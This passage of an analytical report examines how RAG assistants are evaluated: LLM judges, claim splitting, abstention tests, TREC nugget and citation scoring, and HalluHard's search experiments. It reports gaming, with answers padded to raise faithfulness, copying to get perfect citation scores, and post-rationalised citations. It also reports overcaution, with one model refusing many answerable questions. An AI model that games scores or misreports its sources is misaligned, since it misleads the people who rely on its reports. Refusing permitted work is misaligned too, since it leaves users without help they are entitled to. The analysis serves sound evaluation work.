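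Judges also have trouble distinguishing contradicted claims from unmentioned ones. On questions from a medical forum, GPT-4.1 labeled 48.0% of Med-Qwen2's claims as contradicted by the passages, while GPT-4o labeled 5.6% that way. The two judges chose the same label for 32.1% of the claims in that dataset, compared with 96.2% in a dataset based on research abstracts. Under the support rule, the gap on the forum questions is much smaller, with 68.6% of claims failing when GPT-4.1 is the judge and 87.3% when GPT-4o is.

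MedRAGChecker can also check claims against a database of medical facts. For example, a badly chosen passage might support the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, while the database links aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous complication. A company could use a register of its current policies in the same way. Ji and colleagues report that, on claims where adding the database changed the verdict, people agreed with the new verdict 69.8% of the time and with the old one 63.4%. These shares add up to more than 100%, which shouldn't be possible when the two verdicts on each claim are opposites, so it is unclear how much the database helped.

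### How splitting goes wrong

All these scores depend on a language model dividing the answer into claims correctly. Ji and colleagues regard this step as solved, but errors in the division can change the score even when the judge makes no mistakes.

Splitting an answer into claims can lose a qualifier. "Staff may carry over 10 days if their manager agrees" can become "staff may carry over 10 days", which is a different rule. Ji and colleagues prompt the model to keep negations, conditions and words such as "may" inside the claim. *TriQua* (2026) describes a more systematic method, which stores each claim as a basic fact with its qualifiers attached.

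Negation seems to be a weak point in practice. *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system* (Mehta, Ojo and Curry) tested whether various scores could separate harmless rewordings from changes of meaning, using correct answers that a small model had altered in eight ways. On AUC, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, faithfulness reached 0.854 for altered numbers but only 0.542 for negation. The test had just 500 answers across all the types of change, and it can't separate errors in splitting answers into claims from errors in judging those claims. Even so, faithfulness may miss the difference between "is allowed" and "is not allowed", so it needs careful checking before anyone uses it on company rules.

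Some claims can't be checked without context. To check "It must be used by then", for example, we need to know what "it" is and when "then" is. *DecMetrics* (2025) therefore restores the missing context. It also separates out content such as hypothetical examples, which would otherwise count unfairly against an answer. The method in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model label a sentence as having no verifiable claim or as impossible to make stand alone. When restoring context, the model may add details that were never in the answer, a fault also found in TriQua's tests.

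Ji and colleagues inspected 50 sets of claims. In 12, the model had split one fact into several overlapping claims, in 8 it had merged several facts into one, and in 3 it had invented a claim. They consider the splitting harmless, but it changes the denominator of the score. If the model splits one of the six supported claims in the earlier example into three, the score rises from 0.6 to 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. If it splits an unsupported claim into three, the score falls to 0.5. Merging two supported claims with an unsupported one also gives 0.5, because the combined claim counts as unsupported.

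Their example of extra splitting also shows GPT-4.1, whose claims served as the standard, omitting a claim, though they don't mention this. The answer states that metformin is the first-line treatment for type 2 diabetes and that it works by reducing glucose production in the liver, but GPT-4.1 extracted only the part about glucose. A claim that the splitter omits never reaches the judge, so it can't lower the score even if it is false.

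An assistant can also raise its score by padding its answers. Adding ten trivial claims copied from the context, such as the title of the policy, to the ten-claim answer would raise its faithfulness from 0.6 to 0.8 without correcting any errors. Padding may have raised Bal and Puhan's scores too, because their prompt required a disclaimer in every answer, and biomedical abstracts are unlikely to contradict the advice to consult a professional.

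RAGChecker's precision is hard to inflate by padding an answer, because claims that aren't in the gold answer lower the score. Failing the whole answer for one bad claim also discourages padding. Another option is to check whether the answer contains the facts it needs. In the TREC RAG track, human assessors list those facts.

### Context that cannot answer the question

An abstention makes no factual claims about the subject, so its faithfulness is 0 ÷ 0. A tool must skip it or assign it an arbitrary value. Neither option shows whether the assistant was right to abstain, so someone has to check whether the context contained an answer.

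*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

The definition doesn't require a gold answer, so a developer can apply it to any question a user asks. But a context can be sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, so the superseded leave policy is sufficient on its own. If the retriever returns both versions, the context is sufficient only if something in it, such as a date or version number, shows which one applies.

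Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly labelled contexts as sufficient or insufficient in 93% of 115 human-checked cases. Joren and colleagues then used it on three public question sets. One of these, Musique, has questions that require combining up to four facts. Gemini labelled 55.4% of its contexts insufficient, although the questions had been selected as answerable. The 115 checked cases came from other datasets, so some of the Musique labels may be wrong.

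The larger models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, but they were also right surprisingly often, in 35% to 62% of these cases. Memory explains part of this, but the effect remained after the researchers removed questions that the models could answer without any documents. A partial context may supply a fact the model lacks or narrow the choices enough for a good guess.

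A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose all those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small model to decide when to answer, using both the sufficiency label and the main model's confidence. This raised accuracy by 2% to 10% on the questions the system answered. Guessing is harder to justify in a company, where the main model has probably never seen the leave policy and even a correct guess gives the employee no document to rely on.

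Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, test abstention with fictional companies and products, so that models can't answer from memory. Three people wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese, each with at least eight documents. Removing the relevant documents, and leaving others on similar subjects, produced 54 unanswerable versions. Six more cases had contradictory documents or passages cut off in the middle. The prompt told each model to say so if it couldn't answer. The table gives results for five models from 2025 on the English translation:

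| Model | Abstained when it should have (60 questions) | Abstained when it could have answered (54 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3% | 5.6% |
| o3 | 83.3% | 7.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 leads GPT-5 by two questions in the middle column, which could easily be chance, but they differ by 15 questions in the last column. If employees asked 1,000 questions and 100 had no answer in the documents, Claude would give about 3 unfounded answers at these rates and GPT-5 about 7. Claude would also refuse about 333 of the 900 answerable questions, while GPT-5 would refuse about 83. More than half of LIT-RAGBench's questions are unanswerable, so a cautious model looks better there than it would in an office where most questions have answers.

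A model's tendency to abstain isn't fixed either. Claude refused only 14.8% of the original Japanese questions it could have answered.

LIT-RAGBench includes questions whose source documents contradict each other, as two versions of a leave policy might. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the conflict every time, while many other models relied on only one of the documents. But there were only three such questions, and a model that notices half of all conflicts would get all three right one time in eight. The benchmark also gives credit for abstaining or pointing out the conflict, whereas an employee who has two policies with different dates needs the assistant to work out which one is in force.

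## The TREC RAG track: checking content and citations with human assessors

RAGAS and RAGChecker use a language model to check claims. In TREC's RAG track, trained people check the answers and language models then repeat part of the work, so researchers can compare their judgements. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is an evaluation campaign that the US standards institute NIST has run for more than three decades. Organisers set a task, teams submit their systems' output, and NIST's assessors score it.

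The RAG track began in 2024. According to *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025), the organisers took 301 questions from recent Bing searches, choosing ones that need a long answer, such as how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Every system answered from the same collection of 113 million web passages, in at most 400 words, and cited passages for each sentence. Some teams did their own retrieval, while others wrote from a list of 100 passages that the organisers supplied. NIST received 146 runs, each consisting of one system's answers to all the questions. It had the resources to assess only 45 of them, checking content on 56 questions and citations on 36.

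### Nuggets

A faithful answer can still leave out what the reader needed. TREC checks for such omissions using nuggets, which are facts that an assessor can look for in an answer. The method comes from TREC's 2003 question-answering track. For each question, an assessor reads the relevant passages, lists up to 20 nuggets, and marks each one "vital" if a good answer must contain it or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. For the question about African rulers, one vital nugget is that they sold slaves to European traders, and one okay nugget is that their actions had a lasting negative impact on Africa.

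The assessor then reads every answer and decides whether it contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all, going by meaning and not by wording. The main score is

vital nugget recall = vital nuggets fully present ÷ all vital nuggets.

An answer gets no credit for a nugget it only partly contains. Assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write the nuggets from scratch, and about an hour when they edited a list drafted by GPT-4o.

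Nugget recall scores only the nuggets an answer contains, so a system can add false statements without losing points. The citation check partly makes up for this.

### Citation precision and recall

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had already built ALCE, an automatic test of citations. It uses a model trained to decide whether one text implies another to judge whether cited passages support a sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that belong to a fully supported sentence and are not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it just as well.

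TREC uses people and gives partial credit. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the procedure. An assessor reads a sentence and the first passage it cites, and decides whether the passage supports the sentence fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Then

citation precision = total points ÷ citations judged

citation recall = total points ÷ sentences in the answer.

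A sentence without a citation lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged.

Suppose an employee asks how much annual leave carries over. From the current policy, an assessor writes three vital nuggets: 5 days carry over, staff must use them by 31 March, and unused days lapse. The assistant answers in four sentences:

| Sentence | Cited passage | Support | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can carry over 5 days." | Current leave policy | Full | 1 |
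| "You must use them by 31 March, with HR approval." | Current leave policy | Partial | 0.5 |
| "Part-time staff can carry over 3 days." | Sick-pay policy | None | 0 |
| "Unusual cases go to the head of department." | None | None | 0 |

The answer contains two of the three vital nuggets, so nugget recall is 0.67. Citation precision is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5, and citation recall is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.38. ALCE gives no partial credit, so its citation precision and recall would be 0.33 and 0.25.

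Suppose the assistant cites the superseded policy and answers, "You can carry over 10 days, to be used by 30 June." Citation precision and recall are perfect, but the answer contains none of the vital nuggets. As with RAGChecker's gold answer, the nuggets reveal this error only if someone wrote them from the current policy. TREC's assessors have no equivalent authoritative source. They take nuggets from whatever relevant web passages they find, so they can add a false nugget from an outdated page.

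### People and GPT-4o on the same citations

In 2024 Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same sentences and passages as NIST's assessors. The assessors worked from scratch on 22 questions, and on another 14 they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

| | From scratch (6,742 pairs) | Editing GPT-4o's labels (4,165 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 56% | 72% |
| "No support" according to assessors | 35% | 31% |
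| "No support" according to GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

The 56% agreement in the first column is modest, since chance would produce about 34% with three labels. GPT-4o was also more lenient than the assessors, with its labels in that column averaging 0.64 points compared with their 0.53.

The rise to 72% doesn't show that editing produces better labels, because the questions were different and people tend to accept a suggested label unless it is plainly wrong. A company whose staff review a model's verdicts should expect the same effect and have them label at least some answers without seeing the verdict.

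To find out who was right when GPT-4o and NIST's assessors disagreed, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed pairs afresh. The new judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs that the assessors had labelled from scratch, and with the assessors on 31%. For the edited pairs, the figures were 52% and 37%. If we assume that the new judge was always right, and that GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4o was correct on about 78% of all the pairs labelled from scratch and the assessors on about 70%.

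That is a surprising result for trained assessors, but it rests on one person's opinion. The new judge was also lenient, choosing "full support" for half the disputed pairs, whereas the assessors had chosen "no support" for 47% of them, so some of the disagreement may be about how strict to be. A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more than the new judge did, but this is weak evidence because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

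The examples show real errors by both the human assessors and GPT-4o. One assessor marked a cited passage as giving no support for the statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. Assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seem to have relied on what they already knew about the subject. GPT-4o overlooked details at the end of a sentence, failed to distinguish police from security specialists, and gave partial credit to passages that only shared a theme with the sentence.

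These errors largely averaged out when the researchers ranked whole systems. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.79. At 0.79, two rankings put about one pair of systems in ten in the opposite order.

### The 2025 track

For the second edition, the organisers replaced the short questions with 105 requests of two or three sentences each. One is about the impact of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and how equipment and training are changing. Software generated these requests from clusters of related searches, so they are less natural than the 2024 questions (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). GPT-4.1 split each request into parts, and people reviewed the list and edited it where necessary. A second content score measures how many of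 these parts an answer covers. The assessors had time to score content on 22 requests and citations on 17. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B also judged the citations.

The table shows six of the 20 runs whose content the assessors scored entirely by hand:

| Run | Vital nugget recall, assessors | Citation recall, assessors | Citation recall, GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
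| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The run with the best citations had the worst content. Its name suggests that it copied text from the passages instead of generating an answer with a language model, though Upadhyay and colleagues don't describe it. Gao and colleagues had predicted this result in 2023, when they showed that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top passage and citing it. Across all 20 runs, the rank correlation between nugget recall and citation recall is about zero, so a buyer couldn't use one score to predict the other.

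Assessors read only the first cited passage, so a sentence that combines facts from two passages usually gets half a point at most, even if both citations are right. Kun-Third's citation recall of 0.36 therefore does not mean that 64% of its sentences were hallucinations. This scoring also puts a system that combines many sources, as these requests require, at a disadvantage against one that copies.

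GPT-OSS 120B scored citations higher than the assessors did on all 20 runs, by about 0.12 on average. GPT-4o's margin the year before was similar, at 0.11, so leniency towards citations may be common among LLM judges.

### Replacing the assessors

Language models can also write the nuggets and look for them in answers. In 2024 a fully automatic version ranked the systems much as people did, with a tau of 0.89 against assessors who edited the nuggets and 0.73 against assessors who wrote them from scratch. Agreement was far weaker on single questions, where the average tau with edited nuggets was 0.49, so the human and automatic scores differed on which of two answers was better roughly a quarter of the time. That average rose to 0.66 when people supplied the nuggets and GPT-4o only looked for them. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic version is inadequate for debugging individual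 answers. A sensible compromise for a company is to have staff write the nuggets, which they can reuse until the policy changes, and have a model mark the answers.

The resulting scores still need checking against human judgments. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, finding 27% of the edited nuggets fully present in the answers, while the assessors found 36%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient and gave all 20 hand-scored runs a higher vital nugget recall than the assessors did, with an average of 0.34 against 0.25. Applying a correction for GPT-4o's strictness to GPT-4.1 would have moved its scores further from the assessors' scores.

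Researchers disagree most about an earlier step, deciding which passages are relevant to a question. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) describes a range of ways to divide this work between people and models. In 2024, several of the track's organisers went further and concluded that UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade each passage, could replace human assessors for ranking search systems. Clarke and Dietz reject that conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024).

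They accept that the two rankings are similar overall, with a tau of 0.89. But tau falls to 0.51 among the 20 best systems, which researchers most want to tell apart. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a second panel of people might also have reordered these systems. Their scores are similar, and the assessors had judged only 27 questions.

Their argument about circularity is more convincing. A team from the University of Waterloo deliberately built a search system that used GPT-4o to grade and reorder passages, much as UMBRELA does. The system ranked fifth under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under human assessors' judgments. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team adding UMBRELA to its system as a final step. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when UMBRELA was also the judge, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people were. The extra step did improve the systems by human standards,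 so teams have a good reason to add it, but UMBRELA can't measure the systems that use it.

The same can happen with citations. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall, which raised the recall score from 73.6% to 84.8%. People also found the chosen answers better cited, so part of the gain was real. But a score is no longer an independent check once a system has used it to select its own answers.

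Later work has not settled the matter. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites evidence that a model can be misled into grading an irrelevant document as perfectly relevant. It also describes a compromise in which the model grades the cases where it is confident and people grade the rest. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), machine grades on Brazilian collections reproduced the ranking of systems based on human grades on some measures but not on others. In the 2025 track, the best automatic grades matched the assessors' grades on a five-point scale only 34% of the time.

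### Citations added after the fact

Even a citation that an assessor marks as fully supported may not show where the sentence came from. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany. It may write "Berlin" from memory and then attach whichever retrieved passage agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. In their terms the citation is correct, because the passage supports the sentence, but not faithful, because the passage played no part in producing it. (This is a different property from the faithfulness of an answer.)

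Citation scores sometimes detect crude versions of this. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as accurate as those written from passages, but their citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. Better software closes this gap, as *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) showed. It had Llama 3.1 70B write answers with citations, removed the citations, and had a much smaller model add new ones. On ALCE, the new citations had an F1 score of 59.8 and the originals 59.7, so the score can't be used to tell which set came from the model that wrote the answer.

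To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built for RAG, answer questions from five passages with citations. They then copied a few words from a cited statement into a different passage and asked again. The original passage normally stayed in the context, so a model that cites the text it used should not have changed its citation. But Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

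The last figure is misleading, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* when they repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. A model that already cites a passage elsewhere in its answer will probably cite it again, whether or not words have been planted in the passage. Khan and Bhuyan therefore counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied the words from, and checked what happened when nothing was planted.

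In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead. When they added such text to relevant but uncited passages, the model changed its citation in 13% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia (145 of 1,123) and in 2.9% on questions about ordinary web pages. Three versions of the model further trained to search and answer correctly did no better.

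The experiment shows that matching words can determine a citation, which is worrying for anyone who checks an answer by clicking its sources. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the original passage when writing the answer. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to cite supporting text.

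### Changing the context

A more direct test is to change what the documents contain and see whether the answer changes too. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, put each question to 39 models twice, once with a context that contains the answer and once with the key information altered so that the context no longer does. A model should answer the first time and abstain the second. The table gives averages over four sets of questions:

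| Model | Answered when it should have abstained | Abstained when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% |

Most of the 39 models answered too readily, and having Qwen3.6 reason before answering doubled its rate of unfounded answers. All the models are open-weight, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial ones.

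One set of questions came with passages deliberately altered to include false facts. Gemma 4 chose correctly between answering and abstaining on both versions of 69.7% of these questions, but it also gave the passage's answer for only 34.8%. With the original, true passages, the figures were 75.7% and 70.7%. The most likely explanation is that the model often answered from memory instead of from the document. This does no harm when the document is false, but it is a serious fault when the document contains a new rule that replaces one the model learned in training.

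A company can run this test without assessors. It asks its assistant the leave question three times: with the 10-day policy in the index, with the 5-day version in its place, and with neither version in the index. The answers should be "10 days", "5 days" and an abstention. If the second answer is still "10 days", either an old copy remains in the index or the assistant isn't using the document it cites.

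## HalluHard: models that search the web during a conversation

HalluHard scores whole conversations in which models have to find their own sources, from memory or on the web, whereas TREC and FACTS Grounding score a single answer written from documents the organisers supply. Employees often ask follow-up questions. For example, someone who has just learned how much leave carries over may ask whether it can be used in May, and the assistant then answers with its own earlier reply in the context.

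*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in turn, so each conversation contains three answers. Except in coding, the prompt requires an in-text citation for every statement that relies on a source. To save money, the researchers ran only 100 questions in each non-coding area. HalluHard checks cited claims against their sources, whereas FACTS Search, which also gives models a search tool, checks only the final answer.

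### Two ways a citation can fail

A language model extracts the cited claims from each answer, and the researchers sample five of them. For each sampled claim, a program searches the web for the cited source and fetches the full text, including PDFs. A judge then decides whether the source exists as cited and, if so, whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

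A *nonexistent source* is one that the judge cannot match to a real record. For example, a claim that cited "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials" would fail, because the researchers made up that title for a side experiment. A *misreported source* is real but does not contain what the model attributes to it. In an example on the *HalluHard* leaderboard site, a model describes SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but under its criteria the answers to the questions must not change over time.

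HalluHard's grading rules are strict. Under the judge's prompt for legal cases, a wrong year or page number fails a citation, even if the case is real and easy to identify. "Nonexistent" therefore includes real sources cited with a mistake. A claim also fails if the source supports only part of it, whereas TREC's citation precision gives half a point for partial support.

The rules are lenient in other respects. A false statement without a citation never reaches the judge, so a model can avoid some failures by citing less. If the judge cannot open a source because of a technical problem, the claim does not count as a hallucination. The prompt lists "page not found" among these problems, but an invented web address usually produces the same error.

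Coding answers go through a different check. GPT-5-mini, with web search, reads the whole answer and looks for nonexistent software packages, wrong installation instructions, and misused or invented functions. An answer fails if it contains even one such error.

### Checking the judge against people

For the research questions, two people independently extracted and judged every claim in ten answers. The program extracted 128 claims, including all 120 that both people found, three valid claims that both missed, and only one that it should have left out. The program seems to extract claims well, at least on these ten answers.

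The judge agreed with the people on about 88% of verdicts. This figure is harder to interpret because most claims from models without search are bad. If the ten answers had the same share of bad claims as those of Claude Opus 4.5 without search, a judge that flagged every claim would have agreed with the people about 84% of the time.

For the legal cases, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% of the verdicts on whether the source existed and 86% of those on whether it supported the claim. The reviewer could see each verdict before deciding, which probably raised agreement. The same may have happened when TREC's assessors edited GPT-4o's labels.

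Most of the disagreements about existence arose because the judge had not found enough evidence for a reference. In one, it rejected a real court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers. On research questions, it rejected a physics education article cited as pages 637–644 because the publisher's record ended at page 645. When the judge made errors about content, it was sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. It passed a claim that a trademark ruling on the name "Fish-Fri" laid down a general rule about puns, although the reviewer thought the claim went beyond the ruling. It failed a summary of a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the model had added sample questions for physics teachers.

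Fan and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable. The judge is probably good enough to detect large differences between models, but they don't give separate figures for false alarms and missed errors, so readers can't correct the hallucination rates for them.

### What search changes

The researchers tested only two models both with and without search. They left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned, and the open-weight models because their programming interfaces had no built-in search.

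| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, % of claims | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research, % of claims | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine, % of claims | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding, % of answers | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

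Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate. GPT-5.2 had a lower rate than Claude without search but a higher one with it, so a buyer who relied on the results without search would have picked the wrong model for a product that searches.

The averages mean little because they combine three rates per claim with one rate per answer. Claude with search has almost the same rate for research, which is scored per claim, as for coding, which is scored per answer. But if errors are independent, a rate of 29.6% per claim means that about 83% of answers with five claims contain at least one error.

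For research questions, the paper also reports the two kinds of failure separately. It concludes that sources which fail to support a claim are far more common than sources that do not exist, and that search mainly fixes the latter. But the judge's instructions for legal cases, which the research prompt resembles, automatically fail the content of any claim whose source does not exist. The published content failures therefore appear to include the nonexistent sources, and they are indeed within 1.5 points of the overall hallucination rate for both models, with and without search. Subtracting the nonexistent sources from the overall rate gives a better estimate of how often the models misreported real ones:

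| Research questions, % of claims | Nonexistent source | Real source misreported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 |

Search nearly eliminated nonexistent sources for both models. Some of the remaining 6% or 7% may be the judge's mistakes, since its verdicts on existence were wrong about that often in law. The share of GPT-5.2's claims that misreported a real source barely changed. But more of its sources were now real, and the share of those it misreported fell from 66% to 49%. For Claude, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

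Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from which sources the models cited. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. Claude more often cited encyclopedic sources, so its lead may come as much from easier sources as from more careful reading. An assistant that answers from company documents cannot switch to easier sources, but its operator can make sure the index includes the full text of every PDF.

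Company assistants also have an advantage in catching nonexistent sources, because ordinary software can reject any citation that does not match a document in the index, without a judge. Misreported sources are harder to catch, and outdated ones are harder still. For example, an answer of "10 days" that cites the superseded leave policy would pass both of HalluHard's checks.

### Can search make a model worse?

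The hallucination rate was higher with search in two of the eight comparisons, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and by 3.3 points for Claude in coding. These differences are too small to show that some models do better without search.

The law figures come from about 1,500 claims in each condition. Chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference even if the claims were independent, and claims from the same conversation are not. Other settings changed the law scores more than search did. GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Another model, GLM-4.7, had rates from 64.6% to 69.4% when the researchers changed only the temperature, which controls how random its wording is. Its rate did not rise or fall steadily with temperature.

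Claude's increase in coding amounts to about 20 of 600 answers, 13 of them in one language, Elixir. In the same test, search halved GPT-5.2's hallucination rate and lowered it in all four languages. The safest reading is that search brought no measurable benefit in these two cases, which matters because a company may pay for each search.

### Errors that carry over

A model generates each answer from the whole conversation, including its own earlier mistakes. Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. They fell in coding, probably because the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

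To see whether models repeated their mistakes, Fan and colleagues counted how many wrong references from the first answer to a research question came back in later answers:

| Model, without search | Wrong references in first answers | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 (12.5%) |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 (5.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (3.9%) |
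| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 (3.7%) |

HalluHard argues that models start to rely on their own errors. The counts show that models repeat some wrong references, but this repetition explains little of the hallucination rate in later turns. The sample includes about 1,000 claims per model from the two later answers. If each repeated reference caused one of these claims to be hallucinated, repetition would account for about three percentage points of GPT-5.2's rate in those turns and one point of Claude's.

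An early error can also cause later ones without being repeated word for word, for example when the model builds an argument on it. But the follow-up questions may just be harder. The simulated user in law is instructed to ask about specific precedents, and such narrow questions are more difficult to answer from memory. An experiment could separate these explanations by correcting the first answer in half of the conversations and then asking the same follow-up questions in all of them. If the later answers were better in the corrected conversations, the early errors were the cause.

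Suppose a workplace assistant has wrongly told an employee that 10 days carry over until 30 June, and the employee asks, "So can I take them in May?" Even if the retriever now finds the current policy, the context still contains the assistant's earlier answer, which implies yes. A detector that treats the whole conversation as context might accept the mistake as supported. A company can test whether the assistant corrects itself by putting a wrong answer into the conversation history and supplying the right document with the next question.

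### Hard questions and compulsory citations

HalluHard's rates don't measure how often people encounter hallucinations in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the questions to be difficult. The rates also depend heavily on the mix of questions, even within coding. Without reasoning or search, GPT-5.2 failed on 22.7% of answers about Python and 44.0% of those about Elixir. The published score gives the two languages equal weight, although most companies write far more Python.

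Developers' own figures can be much lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% later the same afternoon. OpenAI also lowered the figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. Astra is also much newer than GPT-5.2, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 2% and HalluHard's 38.2% is progress and how much comes from how each rate was measured.

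The requirement to cite may also create errors. HalluHard's prompt for law requires the exact page of a judgment, which the model has to recall from memory if it can't search. A correct statement of the law can therefore count as a hallucination because one digit in the citation is wrong. With search, the model can copy the reference from a web page, so some of the benefit of search in these results may come from more accurate citations rather than more accurate statements of the law.

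This objection does not explain most of the failures. On the research questions, both models misreported real sources more often than they cited nonexistent ones, even without search. Still, to measure how many errors the citation requirement adds, researchers could have the models answer the same questions without it and check whether their statements are true.

The score also doesn't reward usefulness. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling five claims per answer keeps models comparable, since a long answer contributes no more claims than a short one. But a model can score well by making only safe, general claims, because HalluHard has no equivalent of TREC's nuggets.

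### Should models be tested without search?

Developers train commercial models to use search, and many products have it switched on. Some therefore argue that only hallucination test results with search matter, and HalluHard strongly supports this view. Search reversed the two models' ranking and cut Claude's hallucination rate on research questions by almost two thirds, so a test without search can mislead anyone choosing a product that has it.

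The opposing argument is that an agent working through a long task makes hundreds of statements and choices, and searching for each one would be too slow and expensive. The agent has to rely on memory when it doesn't search, and recognise when its memory is not good enough. Jackson and colleagues made a similar argument for their closed-book test.

A side experiment in *HalluHard* suggests that models are bad at recognising this. It used 350 short questions, some about obscure but real things, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist, and others about things that do not exist, such as the height of "Mount Everbriar". Models often abstained when the subject was invented but tended to guess when it was real and obscure. *HalluHard* attributes these guesses to traces of the real subject in the model's training data, which are enough to prompt a guess. An agent that searches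 only when it is unsure will often fail to search for such obscure facts.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A test with search is a better guide to how a finished product will perform, and it doesn't have to assume that the model looks everything up. HalluHard used the default search settings, so its results with search may already include claims that the models wrote from memory. A test without search helps explain why a product fails and shows what happens when its search tool is unavailable. Anyone developing an agent needs both tests and a count of how many claims the agent looked up.

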